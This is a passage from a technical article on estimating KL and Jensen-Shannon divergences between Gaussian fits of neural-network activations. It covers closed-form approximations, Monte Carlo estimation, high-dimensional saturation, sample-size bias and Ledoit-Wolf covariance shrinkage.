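$$\mathrm{JS}(A,B) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_A) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_B).$$

The entropies of the two Gaussians are easy to compute. The difficulty is $H(m)$, the average of $-\ln m(x)$. The logarithm of a single Gaussian density is quadratic in $x$, but $m$ is a sum of two exponentials, and its logarithm doesn't simplify. The mixture of two different Gaussians isn't Gaussian, and it has two peaks if the means are far enough apart. *Geometric Jensen-Shannon Divergence Between Gaussian Measures On Hilbert Space* (Hà and Nielsen, 2025) states that no closed form for the divergence was known at the time of writing, although one exists for Cauchy distributions, which are also bell-shaped but have much heavier tails.

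The upper limit of $\ln 2$ also comes from the mixture. Since $m(x)$ is always at least $\tfrac{1}{2}p_A(x)$, the ratio $p_A(x)/m(x)$ is at most 2, and its logarithm is at most $\ln 2$. The same holds for $p_B$.

The closed-form substitutes all replace $m$ with some Gaussian $q$. This always gives a value that is at least as large as the true JS, because

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_B\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{JS}(A,B) + \mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,q).$$

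To see this, split $\ln(p_A/q)$ into $\ln(p_A/m) + \ln(m/q)$, and do the same for $p_B$. Averaging the first parts gives JS. The second part, $\ln(m/q)$, is the same for both models, so averaging it equally over A and B is the same as averaging it over the mixture $m$, which gives $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,q)$. Nielsen (2025) proves this identity for replacements built from averages of the two densities, but the argument works for any $q$.

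### Moment-matched JS

The most natural replacement is the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the mixture. *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026) calls this kind of moment matching standard practice, and splits the variance of a mixture into the variance within its components and the variance between their means. Write $\delta = \mu_A - \mu_B$ for the mean shift and $\bar\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B)$ for the average covariance. Each model's mean lies $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta$ from the mixture's mean, on opposite sides, so the mixture's covariance is

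$$\Sigma_M = \bar\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\delta\delta^\top .$$

Now put this Gaussian into the KL formula for each model and average the two results. The trace terms average to $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_M^{-1}\bar\Sigma)$ and the mean terms to $\tfrac{1}{4}\delta^\top\Sigma_M^{-1}\delta$. Together these equal $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_M^{-1}\Sigma_M) = d$, which cancels the $-d$ in the formula. Only determinants remain:

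$$\mathrm{JS}_{\text{matched}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma_M| - \tfrac{1}{4}\ln|\Sigma_A| - \tfrac{1}{4}\ln|\Sigma_B| .$$

This requires three log-determinants and no matrix inverse, although it also inherits the bias of log-determinants estimated from few samples.

Moment-matched JS exceeds the true JS by $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,g)$, where $g$ is the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the mixture $m$. This choice of $g$ minimises $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,g)$, so no other Gaussian gives a smaller excess. *Belief-Propagation Decoding of Lattices Using Gaussian Mixtures* (2009) notes that, for one-dimensional mixtures, this minimum KL doesn't appear to have a closed form. A closed form for it would also give one for the true JS.

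The excess can take moment-matched JS above $\ln 2$. A determinant identity separates the effect of the mean shift from that of the covariances:

$$\mathrm{JS}_{\text{matched}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}\delta^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}\delta\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\bar\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_A||\Sigma_B|}} .$$

When the two Gaussians have equal covariances, the last term is zero and the value exceeds $\ln 2$ once the means are more than 3.46 standard deviations apart.

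### Averaging the covariances gives the Bhattacharyya distance

A common shortcut is to average the two means and the two covariances, and leave out the mean-shift term $\tfrac{1}{4}\delta\delta^\top$. The replacement is then a Gaussian with covariance $\bar\Sigma$, and the average of the two KL divergences becomes

$$B(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{8}\delta^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\bar\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_A||\Sigma_B|}} .$$

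This is the *Bhattacharyya distance* between the two Gaussians, defined in general as $-\ln\int\sqrt{p_A(x)\,p_B(x)}\,dx$. The integral measures the overlap between the two densities. It is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they separate, so the distance has no upper limit. The covariance term is the same as in moment-matched JS, so the two quantities are equal when the means are equal. Otherwise the Bhattacharyya distance is larger, because $\ln(1+x) < x$ for $x > 0$.

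El Gammal, Buscicchio and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LISA inference with Gaussian processes*, give this expression as an approximation to JS without calling it the Bhattacharyya distance. They tested a faster way to infer the properties of gravitational-wave sources for LISA, a planned space-based detector, and used JS to measure how closely its results matched those of an established method. They found that the approximation, which requires the two Gaussians to be sufficiently similar, held for JS values up to about 0.1 nats in fewer than 11 dimensions. They inferred at most 11 parameters. For their main results, they estimated JS from samples instead.

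They also use the approximation to interpret the JS values. According to the paper, a JS of 0.05 corresponds to either a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations in every parameter or an error of about 15% in every parameter's spread. The 15% figure agrees with their formula, but the 0.08 figure doesn't. With between 8 and 11 parameters, as in their three test cases, the formula gives a shift of 0.19 to 0.22 standard deviations in each.

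### Geometric JS

Nielsen (2019), in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*, takes a different route. He replaces the mixture, which is the arithmetic mean of the densities, with their geometric mean $\sqrt{p_A(x)\,p_B(x)}$, divided by its integral $Z$ so that it is again a probability density. The logarithm of this density is the average of two quadratics plus a constant, so it is also quadratic, and the density is Gaussian. Its covariance is the harmonic mean of the two covariances,

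$$\Sigma_G = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_A^{-1}+\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_B^{-1}\right)^{-1},$$

and its mean is an average of the two means in which the model with less variance counts for more:

$$\mu_G = \Sigma_G\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_A^{-1}\mu_A+\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_B^{-1}\mu_B\right).$$

There is an easier way to compute the divergence. The KL from $p_A$ to the geometric mean is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B) + \ln Z$, and the KL from $p_B$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,A) + \ln Z$. Since $-\ln Z$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, their average is

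$$\mathrm{JS}_{\text{geometric}} = \tfrac{1}{4}J(A,B) - B(A,B),$$

where $J$ is the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both orders.

The formula made geometric JS popular, and Nielsen cites uses in variational inference and in detecting tiny objects in remote-sensing images. Unlike true JS, however, geometric JS has no upper limit, and its square root isn't a metric. The square root of true JS obeys the triangle inequality, so for three checkpoints of a training run, the square root between the first and last is at most the sum of the square roots between consecutive checkpoints. Nielsen gives a counterexample for geometric JS with three distributions over two outcomes, where the square root between two of them is 1.026 but the square roots from each to the third add up to only 0.836.

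The name "geometric JS" can also refer to more than one quantity. Both of Nielsen's papers define a version with the two arguments of each KL swapped, so that the KL runs from the geometric mean to each model. This version equals the Bhattacharyya distance for any densities. The 2019 paper's example compares a standard Gaussian in two dimensions with one that has a shifted mean and correlated coordinates. For this pair, geometric JS is 1.263 nats, the swapped version is 0.862 and moment-matched JS is 0.570. The 2025 article adds an "extended" version that doesn't divide by $Z$ and equals $\tfrac{1}{4}J + e^{-B} - 1$. The extended version is an f-divergence, so projecting the activations onto fewer dimensions can't increase it, a guarantee the normalised version lacks. Weighted versions also exist, with a weight $\alpha$ that applies to the second distribution in the 2019 paper and the first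 in the 2025 article.

### Estimating the true value by sampling

Random sampling (the Monte Carlo method) can estimate the true JS of the two fitted Gaussians to any desired precision:

1. Draw half of the points from each Gaussian. A draw from A is $\mu_A + L_A z$, where $L_A$ is the Cholesky factor of $\Sigma_A$ and $z$ holds $d$ independent standard normal numbers.
2. At each point, compute the log-ratio $\ell(x) = \ln p_A(x) - \ln p_B(x)$ from the two Cholesky factors.
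3. Average $\ln(1+e^{-\ell})$ over the draws from A, and $\ln(1+e^{\ell})$ over the draws from B. Subtract the mean of these two averages from $\ln 2$.

The densities themselves can underflow to zero, as determinants can, so the code should work only with their logarithms.

The precision depends on how far apart the Gaussians are. For unit-variance Gaussians one standard deviation apart, 10,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.004 nats on a true value of 0.111. At a shift of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0005 on a true value of 0.00125, or 40%, and some estimates will be negative. Nielsen recommends adding a correction to each term that averages to zero and keeps every term nonnegative. For draws from A, the term becomes

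$$\ln\frac{p_A(x)}{m(x)} + \frac{m(x)}{p_A(x)} - 1 ,$$

and draws from B use $p_B$ in the same way. When the shift is small, the correction also cancels most of the noise. At a shift of 0.1, it reduces the error from about 40% to about 1.4% with the same number of draws. It is harmful when the Gaussians are far apart, because $m(x)/p_A(x)$ is then enormous at a few rare points.

Drawing more samples reduces only the sampling error in the estimate of the integral. It doesn't correct errors in the fitted means and covariances. The result still estimates the JS divergence between the two fitted Gaussians, which can differ from the JS divergence between the activation distributions.

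A variant of the procedure gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error, on the true JS between the activation distributions themselves, whether or not they are Gaussian. It fits the Gaussians on one set of activations, then replaces the draws in steps 2 and 3 with other, real activations from each model. The result is a lower bound because the Gaussians are now used only to estimate the probability that each activation came from each model. The average log score of these estimates is highest when they use the true densities, and the result then equals JS.

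### How far the quantities differ

The table gives values in nats for pairs of Gaussians. The true values come from numerical integration and the others from the formulas above.

| Pair of Gaussians | True JS | Moment-matched | Bhattacharyya | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit variances, shift 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| Unit variances, shift 0.5 | 0.0303 | 0.0303 | 0.0313 | 0.0313 |
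| Unit variances, shift 1 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Unit variances, shift 2 | 0.337 | 0.347 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit variances, shift 4 | 0.633 | 0.805 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unit variances, shift 10 | 0.693 | 1.63 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Equal means, variances 1 and 100 | 0.433 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 11.4 |
| The two-coordinate example used for KL | 0.224 | 0.280 | 0.312 | 0.595 |

For small shifts, all four are close to the squared shift divided by 8, a quarter of the KL divergence. Moment-matched JS stays accurate over the widest range of shifts and is only 3% too high at a shift of two standard deviations. At a shift of 10, the matched Gaussian fits the mixture poorly because its single peak lies in the nearly empty region between the mixture's two peaks. Even so, moment-matched JS grows only logarithmically with the shift, while the Bhattacharyya and geometric values grow with the square of the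 shift.

The values in each row never decrease from left to right, and the formulas imply this order for any pair of Gaussians. Bhattacharyya and geometric JS are equal whenever the covariances are equal, so a test on Gaussians with a shared covariance can't show which one a program computes. The two measures differ sharply when the variances differ sharply, because geometric JS contains the Jeffreys divergence, which is very large when one model has almost no variance in a direction where the other model varies.

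The choice of measure can also change which pair of models looks more different. True JS and the Bhattacharyya distance are both larger for the unit-variance pair with a shift of 4 than for the pair with variances 1 and 100. Geometric JS is much larger for the second pair, and moment-matched JS is very slightly larger for it.

A reported value above 0.693 nats (1 bit in papers that use base-2 logarithms) can't be true JS, but a lower value could be any of the four. If the paper or its code gives a formula, the covariance in it usually shows which one was computed. A $\tfrac{1}{4}\delta\delta^\top$ term means moment-matched JS, a plain average of covariances means the Bhattacharyya distance, and an average of inverse covariances usually means geometric JS. If there is no formula and no mention of sampling, the value is ambiguous.

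### Saturation in high dimension

The unit-variance rows of the table apply in any number of dimensions, as long as the two covariances are equal. Ali and Silvey showed in 1966 that any f-divergence between two such Gaussians equals the same divergence between two one-dimensional Gaussians with unit variance. The distance between the one-dimensional means is the *Mahalanobis distance*, $\Delta = \sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$. *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family* (Nielsen and Okamura, 2022) builds on this result. Both KL and true JS are f-divergences, and both increase with $\Delta$.

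Suppose each of 4,096 independent coordinates shifts by 0.1 standard deviations. It would be almost impossible to tell from one coordinate of a single activation which model produced it. But the squared shifts add up across coordinates, so $\Delta = 0.1\times\sqrt{4096} = 6.4$. The KL divergence is 20.5 nats and the true JS is 0.691, just below its limit of 0.693. If every shift doubles, KL quadruples to 81.9 nats, but the true JS rises by only 0.002. Sampling noise can easily hide a difference that small, so the true JS is no longer a practical way to rank the two changes.

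True JS is the average information, in nats, that one activation gives about which of two equally likely models produced it. It saturates at $\ln 2$ nats, or one bit, because there are only two possible answers. At $\Delta = 6.4$, an observer who sees one activation and makes the best possible guess names the wrong model only about 7 times in 10,000, according to an error-rate formula that Nielsen and Okamura quote, so a larger shift can hardly improve the guess.

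Small changes in variance have the same effect. If each of 4,096 directions has 10% more variance in one model than in the other, the true JS is already about 0.65 nats, while the moment-matched JS is 2.32.

The hidden dimension therefore strongly affects true JS. The same shift of 0.1 standard deviations per coordinate gives 0.49 nats at $d = 768$ and 0.69 at $d = 4096$. Dividing by $d$ wouldn't make these values comparable, since true JS doesn't grow in proportion to $d$ even when the difference is spread evenly across coordinates.

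In high dimension, even small shifts in each coordinate can also make the approximation that El Gammal and colleagues used inaccurate. With equal covariances, a Bhattacharyya distance of 0.1 nats corresponds to $\Delta = 0.89$ at any width. Spread evenly over 4,096 independent coordinates, this is only 0.014 standard deviations in each. For larger shifts, the Bhattacharyya distance can still rank models because it doesn't saturate, but it no longer estimates JS.

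KL or the Bhattacharyya distance is therefore better than true JS for ranking models at full width. Another option is to compute true JS after projecting both sets of activations onto the same few directions. This can keep the value well below $\ln 2$, but, like a projected KL, it misses differences outside those directions.

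## What happens when samples are few relative to the hidden dimension

The examples so far assumed exact means and covariances. In practice, both are estimated from a limited number of activations, and a divergence computed from these estimates is called a *plug-in estimate*. Plug-in estimates are much too high unless the sample count $n$ is far larger than the hidden dimension $d$. For example, two batches of activations from the same model, on separate texts from the same source, can appear to differ by more than a thousand nats.

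### When the covariance has no inverse

The sample covariance is computed from $n$ centred activations. They sum to zero, so the last is determined by the others, and they span at most $n-1$ dimensions. The sample variance is exactly zero along any direction perpendicular to all of them. For example, 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each give a covariance matrix with at least 3,097 zero eigenvalues.

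If $n$ is no larger than $d$, at least one eigenvalue of the sample covariance $S$ is zero, so $S$ has no inverse and its determinant is zero. Each fitted Gaussian then puts all its probability on a lower-dimensional slice of the space, and two independent samples almost never give the same slice. The KL divergence is therefore infinite in both directions and the true JS divergence is $\ln 2$, even if both samples came from the same model. For this reason, Tumminello, Lillo and Mantegna (2007), in *Kullback-Leibler distance as a measure of the information filtered from multivariate data*, rule out KL for comparing sample matrices with fewer observations than variables.

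Software doesn't always report the problem. Rounding can turn a zero eigenvalue into a tiny positive number, and the program then returns an enormous but finite divergence. Some code uses a pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the nonzero eigenvalues, and replaces the determinant with the product of those eigenvalues. The result is finite but isn't a KL divergence, because it ignores every direction in which model B's sample didn't vary. It can also be negative. If two samples have the same mean and the same nonzero eigenvalues but vary along perpendicular directions, the trace is zero and the formula gives $-d/2$.

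### Why an invertible covariance is not enough

The sample covariance of Gaussian data is invertible once $n$ exceeds $d$. But Ledoit and Wolf (2004) warn in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* that inverting it dramatically amplifies estimation error when $d/n$ is below one but not negligible.

The Marchenko-Pastur law shows how large the errors in the eigenvalues are. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) dates the law to 1967. It describes the spectrum of a sample covariance when $d$ and $n$ are both large and their ratio $\gamma = d/n$ is fixed. If every true variance is 1, with no correlations, the sample eigenvalues don't gather at 1. They spread out with density

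$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm = (1\pm\sqrt{\gamma})^2,$$

between the limits $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$. With twice as many samples as dimensions, $\gamma = 0.5$ and the eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.91. When $\gamma$ is above 1, a fraction $1-1/\gamma$ of the eigenvalues is zero, as an appendix of *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (2026) notes. For 1,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions this is 76%, which matches the 3,097 zeros above.

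These small and large eigenvalues arise by chance. *Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory* points out that all directions are equally informative here, even though the sample spectrum can suggest that some are more informative than others. Ledoit and Wolf explain the effect by noting that no set of perpendicular axes gives more spread-out variances than the eigenvectors do. The principal directions of a sample are therefore partly the ones in which that sample happened to vary unusually much or unusually little. This happens for any true covariance, so the largest sample eigenvalues tend to be too high and the smallest too low.

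KL is far more sensitive to underestimated eigenvalues than to overestimated ones. Take the true Gaussian as A and the fitted one as B, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Along the direction with the smallest sample eigenvalue, B's variance is 0.086 and A's is 1, so the ratio of A's variance to B's is 11.7 and the contribution to KL(A‖B) is 4.1 nats. Along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, the ratio is 0.34 and the contribution is 0.2 nats. The errors don't cancel when averaged over directions, because the sample eigenvalues average to the correct value of 1 but their inverses average $1/(1-\gamma) = 2$.

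### The expected KL between two samples from one Gaussian

Suppose we draw two independent samples of $n$ activations each from a single Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and compute the plug-in KL between them. The true divergence is zero. The expected plug-in value has an exact formula, which we can derive term by term from the KL formula.

Both log-determinants have the same expected value, because the two samples have the same size and source, so they cancel.

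The trace term $\mathrm{tr}(S_B^{-1}S_A)$ requires the average of $S_B^{-1}$. Applying the same linear map to both samples doesn't change KL, so we can choose one that makes $\Sigma$ the identity. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, give the facts needed. (Variants of the language model GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the proofs in this paper and the authors checked them, but the facts used here are standard.) Centring uses up one sample, so $S_B$ behaves like the covariance of $m = n-1$ activations with a known mean. A diagonal entry of $S_B^{-1}$ is $m$ divided by a sum of squares, namely what remains of one coordinate after a regression has predicted it from the other $d-1$. With so many predictors, the regression also fits noise, and the remainder is too small. It follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-d+1$ degrees of freedom, and the average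 of its inverse is $1/(m-d-1)$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[S_B^{-1}] = \frac{m}{m-d-1}\,I .$$

$S_A$ is independent of $S_B$ and averages to the identity, so the trace has expected value $dm/(m-d-1)$. Subtracting $d$ leaves $d(d+1)/(m-d-1)$.

For the mean term, the difference between the two sample means has covariance $2I/n$ and is independent of $S_B$. Its expected contribution is $2dm/(n(m-d-1))$. Altogether,

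$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{plug-in}}] = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d(d+1)}{m-d-1} + \frac{2dm}{n(m-d-1)}\right].$$

The expected divergence is finite only if $n$ is at least $d+3$. With $d+1$ or $d+2$ samples, the sample covariance has an inverse, but the expected divergence is infinite. Tumminello and colleagues derived the covariance part in 2007 to measure the noise in correlations between stock returns. For 100 stocks over 748 trading days, the covariance part is 7.81 nats.

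| $d$ | $n$ | Sample eigenvalues if all true ones are 1 | Expected plug-in KL, in nats (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 52 |
| 768 | 10,000 | 0.52 to 1.63 | 32 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.13 to 2.69 | 1,420 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.64 to 1.45 | 88 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.88 to 1.13 | 8.4 |

These errors are large compared with the differences someone might want to detect. For example, a 10% increase in every variance adds 9.6 nats at $d = 4096$, which is only about a ninth of the error at 100,000 samples. The table applies when the two samples come from separate texts. If two similar models are run on the same texts, much of the noise cancels.

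When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the expected error is approximately the number of parameters in the Gaussian divided by $n$. For $d = 4096$, the Gaussian has about 8.4 million parameters, so reducing the expected error to 1 nat takes about 8.4 million independent activations. This agrees with a general result that Le Priol, Scieur and colleagues (2021) review in *Convergence Rates for the MAP of an Exponential Family*: the expected KL from a true distribution to a fitted one approaches half the parameter count divided by $n$. The error here is twice as large because both distributions are fitted.

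Because the number of parameters grows with the square of $d$, the error grows with $d$ even when the ratio of samples to dimensions is fixed. At $d = 4096$, ten samples per dimension still give an error of 228 nats.

Keeping only the diagonal of the covariance, as Aida and Bollegala did, gives more stable results because there are fewer parameters to estimate. At $d = 4096$ there are 8,192, so with 10,000 samples the expected error is 0.8 nats, compared with 1,420 for the full covariance. Projecting onto 50 directions chosen in advance reduces the error to 0.13 nats. Both methods are more stable because they ignore some of the ways the models could differ.

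The formula does not depend on the true covariance. Tumminello and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the size of the expected error is known even when the covariance isn't. A direction with almost no variance adds as much to the expected error as any other, so activations with most of their variance in a few directions do not need fewer samples.

Repeating the measurement and averaging the results doesn't help either, because the error is much the same each time. For the KL from a fitted Gaussian to the true one, Tumminello and colleagues give an approximate standard deviation of $d/(2n)$ when $d$ is large and $n$ is much larger still. With 100 variables and 748 observations, this KL averages 3.54 nats with a standard deviation of only 0.07. However, Sellke and Yin prove that each additional sample lowers the expected KL from the true Gaussian to the fitted one, but by less than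 the sample before it.

For Gaussian data, one can correct the plug-in KL directly. Multiplying $S_B^{-1}$ by $(m-d-1)/m$ removes the trace's inflation on average, and a further subtraction from the mean term accounts for the noise in the two sample means. The corrected value is right on average even when the models differ. It still fluctuates from sample to sample, and it can be negative when the models are nearly identical.

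### The bias of log-determinants and of JS

The three log-determinants in moment-matched JS are biased too, because spreading eigenvalues around a fixed average lowers their product. If two true eigenvalues of 1 come out as 0.5 and 1.5, the product falls from 1 to 0.75. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, give the exact expected error for Gaussian data. In the present notation it is

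$$\tau_{m,d} = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\left[\psi\!\left(\frac{m-k+1}{2}\right) - \ln\frac{m}{2}\right],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The sum has one term per dimension because $m^d|S|/|\Sigma|$ has the same distribution as a product of $d$ independent chi-squared variables, with degrees of freedom running from $m$ down to $m-d+1$. For $d = 100$ and $n = 201$, $\tau$ is $-31.0$, so the sample determinant is typically too small by a factor of about 30 trillion.

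The errors in moment-matched JS don't cancel, because pooling the two samples doubles the data. If both samples come from one Gaussian, the average covariance $\bar S = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_A+S_B)$ has $2m$ degrees of freedom, and its log-determinant is too low by only 13.8, compared with 31.0 for each separate covariance. Half of the gap, 8.6 nats, remains in moment-matched JS, and noise in the means brings the total to about 8.7. This is more than twelve times $\ln 2$, the upper limit of true JS. At $d = 4096$, the expected value is 267 nats with 10,000 samples and 21 nats with 100,000. Geometric JS also contains inverse covariances and averages about 17 nats for $d = 100$ and $n = 201$.

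Estimating the true JS of the fitted Gaussians by Monte Carlo sampling doesn't avoid the problem. For $d = 100$ and $n = 201$, the Bhattacharyya distance between the two fitted Gaussians is about 8.8 nats, so they hardly overlap and their true JS is 0.693, the maximum. Unlike 8.7, this value is possible, so a reader would conclude that the two models have completely different activations. The variant that evaluates the fitted Gaussians on fresh activations avoids this error. It is a lower bound on the true JS between the activation distributions, so it averages zero or less when the models are the same.

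Cai and colleagues correct the log-determinant by subtracting the expected error, which gives $\ln|S| - \tau_{m,d}$. The correction requires that $d$ not exceed $m = n-1$. (The paper states this as dimension no larger than $n$, because it writes the number of observations as $n+1$.) They bound the mean squared error that remains by

$$-2\ln\!\left(1-\frac{d}{m}\right) + \frac{10\,d}{3m(m-d)} .$$

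For $d = 100$ and $n = 201$, the typical remaining error is about 1.2, compared with an initial bias of 31. For $d = 4096$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the typical remaining error is about 1, compared with an initial bias of 985.

The remaining error doesn't vanish if $d$ and $n$ grow in proportion. Cai and colleagues prove that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below $2d/m$, so for $d = 100$ and $n = 201$ every estimator has a root-mean-square error of at least 1 for some covariance. They also show that when $d$ exceeds the number of samples, consistent estimation is impossible even if the covariance is known to be a multiple of the identity. Shrinkage, the usual remedy in that case, makes the estimated covariance matrix invertible but can't recover the missing information.

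The correction for moment-matched JS is to subtract $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_{2m,d}-\tau_{m,d})$. Apart from the small contribution of the means, this is exact only when the two models have the same covariance. Otherwise it is approximate, because the pooled covariance doesn't follow the distribution used to derive $\tau_{2m,d}$.

When the sample counts are equal, the correction doesn't change KL, because the two log-determinants have the same bias and it cancels in their difference. The correction matters a great deal when the counts differ. Suppose we collect 100,000 activations from a base model and 10,000 from a fine-tuned model, with $d = 4096$, and the two distributions are identical. The expected plug-in value of KL(tuned‖base) is about 540 nats, of which 450 come from the log-determinants, while KL(base‖tuned) is about 970 nats. The gap between the two orders comes entirely from the sample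 counts, though it could be mistaken for a sign that fine-tuning removed variation.

### Why tokens from one text count for less

The formulas above assume independent activations, but tokens from the same text share a topic and context, so their activations are not independent. The effective sample count, meaning the number of independent activations that would give equally accurate estimates, is therefore lower than the number of tokens.

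A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose each text has $T$ tokens, and the activations of any two tokens in the same text have correlation $r$ along some direction. For $n$ tokens in total, the effective count for the mean along that direction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(T-1)\,r}.$$

If the activations are jointly Gaussian, $r^2$ replaces $r$ for the variance, because the squares of two Gaussian variables with correlation $r$ have correlation $r^2$. The correlation therefore affects the covariance estimate less than the mean estimate.

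With 1,000 texts of 500 tokens and $r = 0.1$, the 500,000 tokens are equivalent to about 9,800 independent activations for estimating the mean and 83,500 for estimating the variance. If the same correlation applies in every direction and $d = 4096$, the expected KL between two such samples from one model is roughly 106 nats, compared with 17 if the tokens were independent. Real correlations differ between directions and are probably stronger between neighbouring tokens, so there is no single effective sample size.

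Splitting the covariance into variation between texts and variation within texts gives an estimate of the correlation $r$. In this model, the share of the variance that lies between texts is $r + (1-r)/T$. If each text has $T = 500$ tokens and a tenth of the variance along a direction lies between texts, $r$ is about 0.098.

For a fixed number of tokens, many short texts are better than a few long ones. A single text of any length is equivalent to at most $1/r$ independent activations for estimating the mean and $1/r^2$ for the variance, or 10 and 100 when $r = 0.1$. Taking 50 tokens from each of 10,000 texts also yields 500,000 tokens, but these are equivalent to about 336,000 independent activations for the variance, and the expected KL falls to about 25 nats. This reasoning assumes that early and late positions are interchangeable, which isn't true of the first few tokens of a text.

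Having more tokens than dimensions does not guarantee enough data. Ten texts of 500 tokens give 5,000 activations, which usually produce an invertible covariance at $d = 4096$ because tokens vary within each text. With $r = 0.1$, however, these activations estimate the variance only as well as about 830 independent ones would, and the program returns a divergence without any warning.

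## The Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage estimator

A shrinkage estimator replaces the sample covariance $S$ with a weighted average of $S$ and a much simpler matrix, called the target. Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 paper uses the covariance of a perfectly round cloud as the target, with the same variance in every direction and no correlations. The estimator is

$$\hat\Sigma = \hat\rho\,\hat v I + (1-\hat\rho)\,S,\qquad \hat v = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d},$$

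where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\hat v$ is the average variance of the activation's entries. The weight $\hat\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the *shrinkage intensity*. At 0 the estimator is just $S$, and at 1 it keeps nothing from the sample except the total variance. Ledoit and Wolf derive the best intensity and show how to estimate it from the data, so the user has nothing to tune.

### The best shrinkage intensity

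"Best" means the smallest expected Frobenius loss, which is the squared error summed over all entries of the matrix. Following the paper, we divide this sum by $d$ and write $\|A\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(AA^\top)/d$, so the identity matrix has norm 1 in any dimension.

Suppose first that we know the true covariance $\Sigma$. For a fixed intensity $\rho$ and a target $vI$, the error of the weighted average is $\rho(vI-\Sigma) + (1-\rho)(S-\Sigma)$. The sample covariance is right on average, so the cross term vanishes when we take the expected square:

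$$\mathbb{E}\|\rho vI + (1-\rho)S - \Sigma\|^2 = \rho^2\|vI-\Sigma\|^2 + (1-\rho)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|S-\Sigma\|^2 .$$

The first term is the bias from using a target with the wrong shape. It is smallest when $v$ is the average of the true variances, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The second term is the sampling noise in $S$. Now write $\alpha^2 = \|\Sigma - vI\|^2$ for the squared distance from the target to the truth, and $\beta^2 = \mathbb{E}\|S-\Sigma\|^2$ for the error of the sample covariance. Setting the derivative with respect to $\rho$ to zero gives

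$$\rho^* = \frac{\beta^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2} = \frac{\beta^2}{\delta^2},\qquad \delta^2 = \mathbb{E}\|S-vI\|^2 .$$

The two denominators are equal, again because $S$ is right on average. So the best intensity is the error of $S$ divided by the total dispersion of $S$ around the target. The expected loss at this intensity is $\alpha^2\beta^2/\delta^2$, which is a fraction $\rho^*$ lower than the loss of $S$. For example, an optimal intensity of 0.5 means shrinkage halves the expected loss.

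For Gaussian data, an identity that Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, use gives $\beta^2 = [\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)]/(nd)$. The first part usually dominates in high dimension, which leads to a simple approximation:

$$\rho^* \approx \frac{d/n}{d/n + \alpha^2/v^2}.$$

The intensity depends on two things: the number of dimensions per sample, and how uneven the true spectrum is relative to its average.

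### Estimating the intensity from data

The formula for $\rho^*$ contains the unknown $\Sigma$. But it needs only a few summary numbers rather than the whole matrix, and those are much easier to estimate. After subtracting the mean from each activation $x_k$ and computing $S$ (here with division by $n$), the algorithm is:

1. Compute the average variance, $\hat v = \mathrm{tr}(S)/d$.
2. Compute the dispersion of $S$ around the target, $\hat\delta^2 = \|S-\hat vI\|^2$.
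3. Estimate the error of $S$ as $\bar\beta^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^n\|x_kx_k^\top - S\|^2$.
4. Cap the estimated error at the dispersion, $\hat\beta^2 = \min(\bar\beta^2,\hat\delta^2)$.
5. Set $\hat\rho = \hat\beta^2/\hat\delta^2$ and form the weighted average.

Step 3 works because $S$ is the average of the $n$ matrices $x_kx_k^\top$. Their scatter around $S$ estimates the variance of a single matrix, and averaging $n$ independent matrices divides that variance by $n$. The cap in step 4 keeps $\hat\rho$ from exceeding 1, because a larger value would give $S$ a negative weight. Although the true $\beta^2$ never exceeds the true $\delta^2$, its estimate can exceed the estimate of $\delta^2$, especially when the true covariance is close to the target. Ledoit and Wolf note that the cap rarely takes effect.

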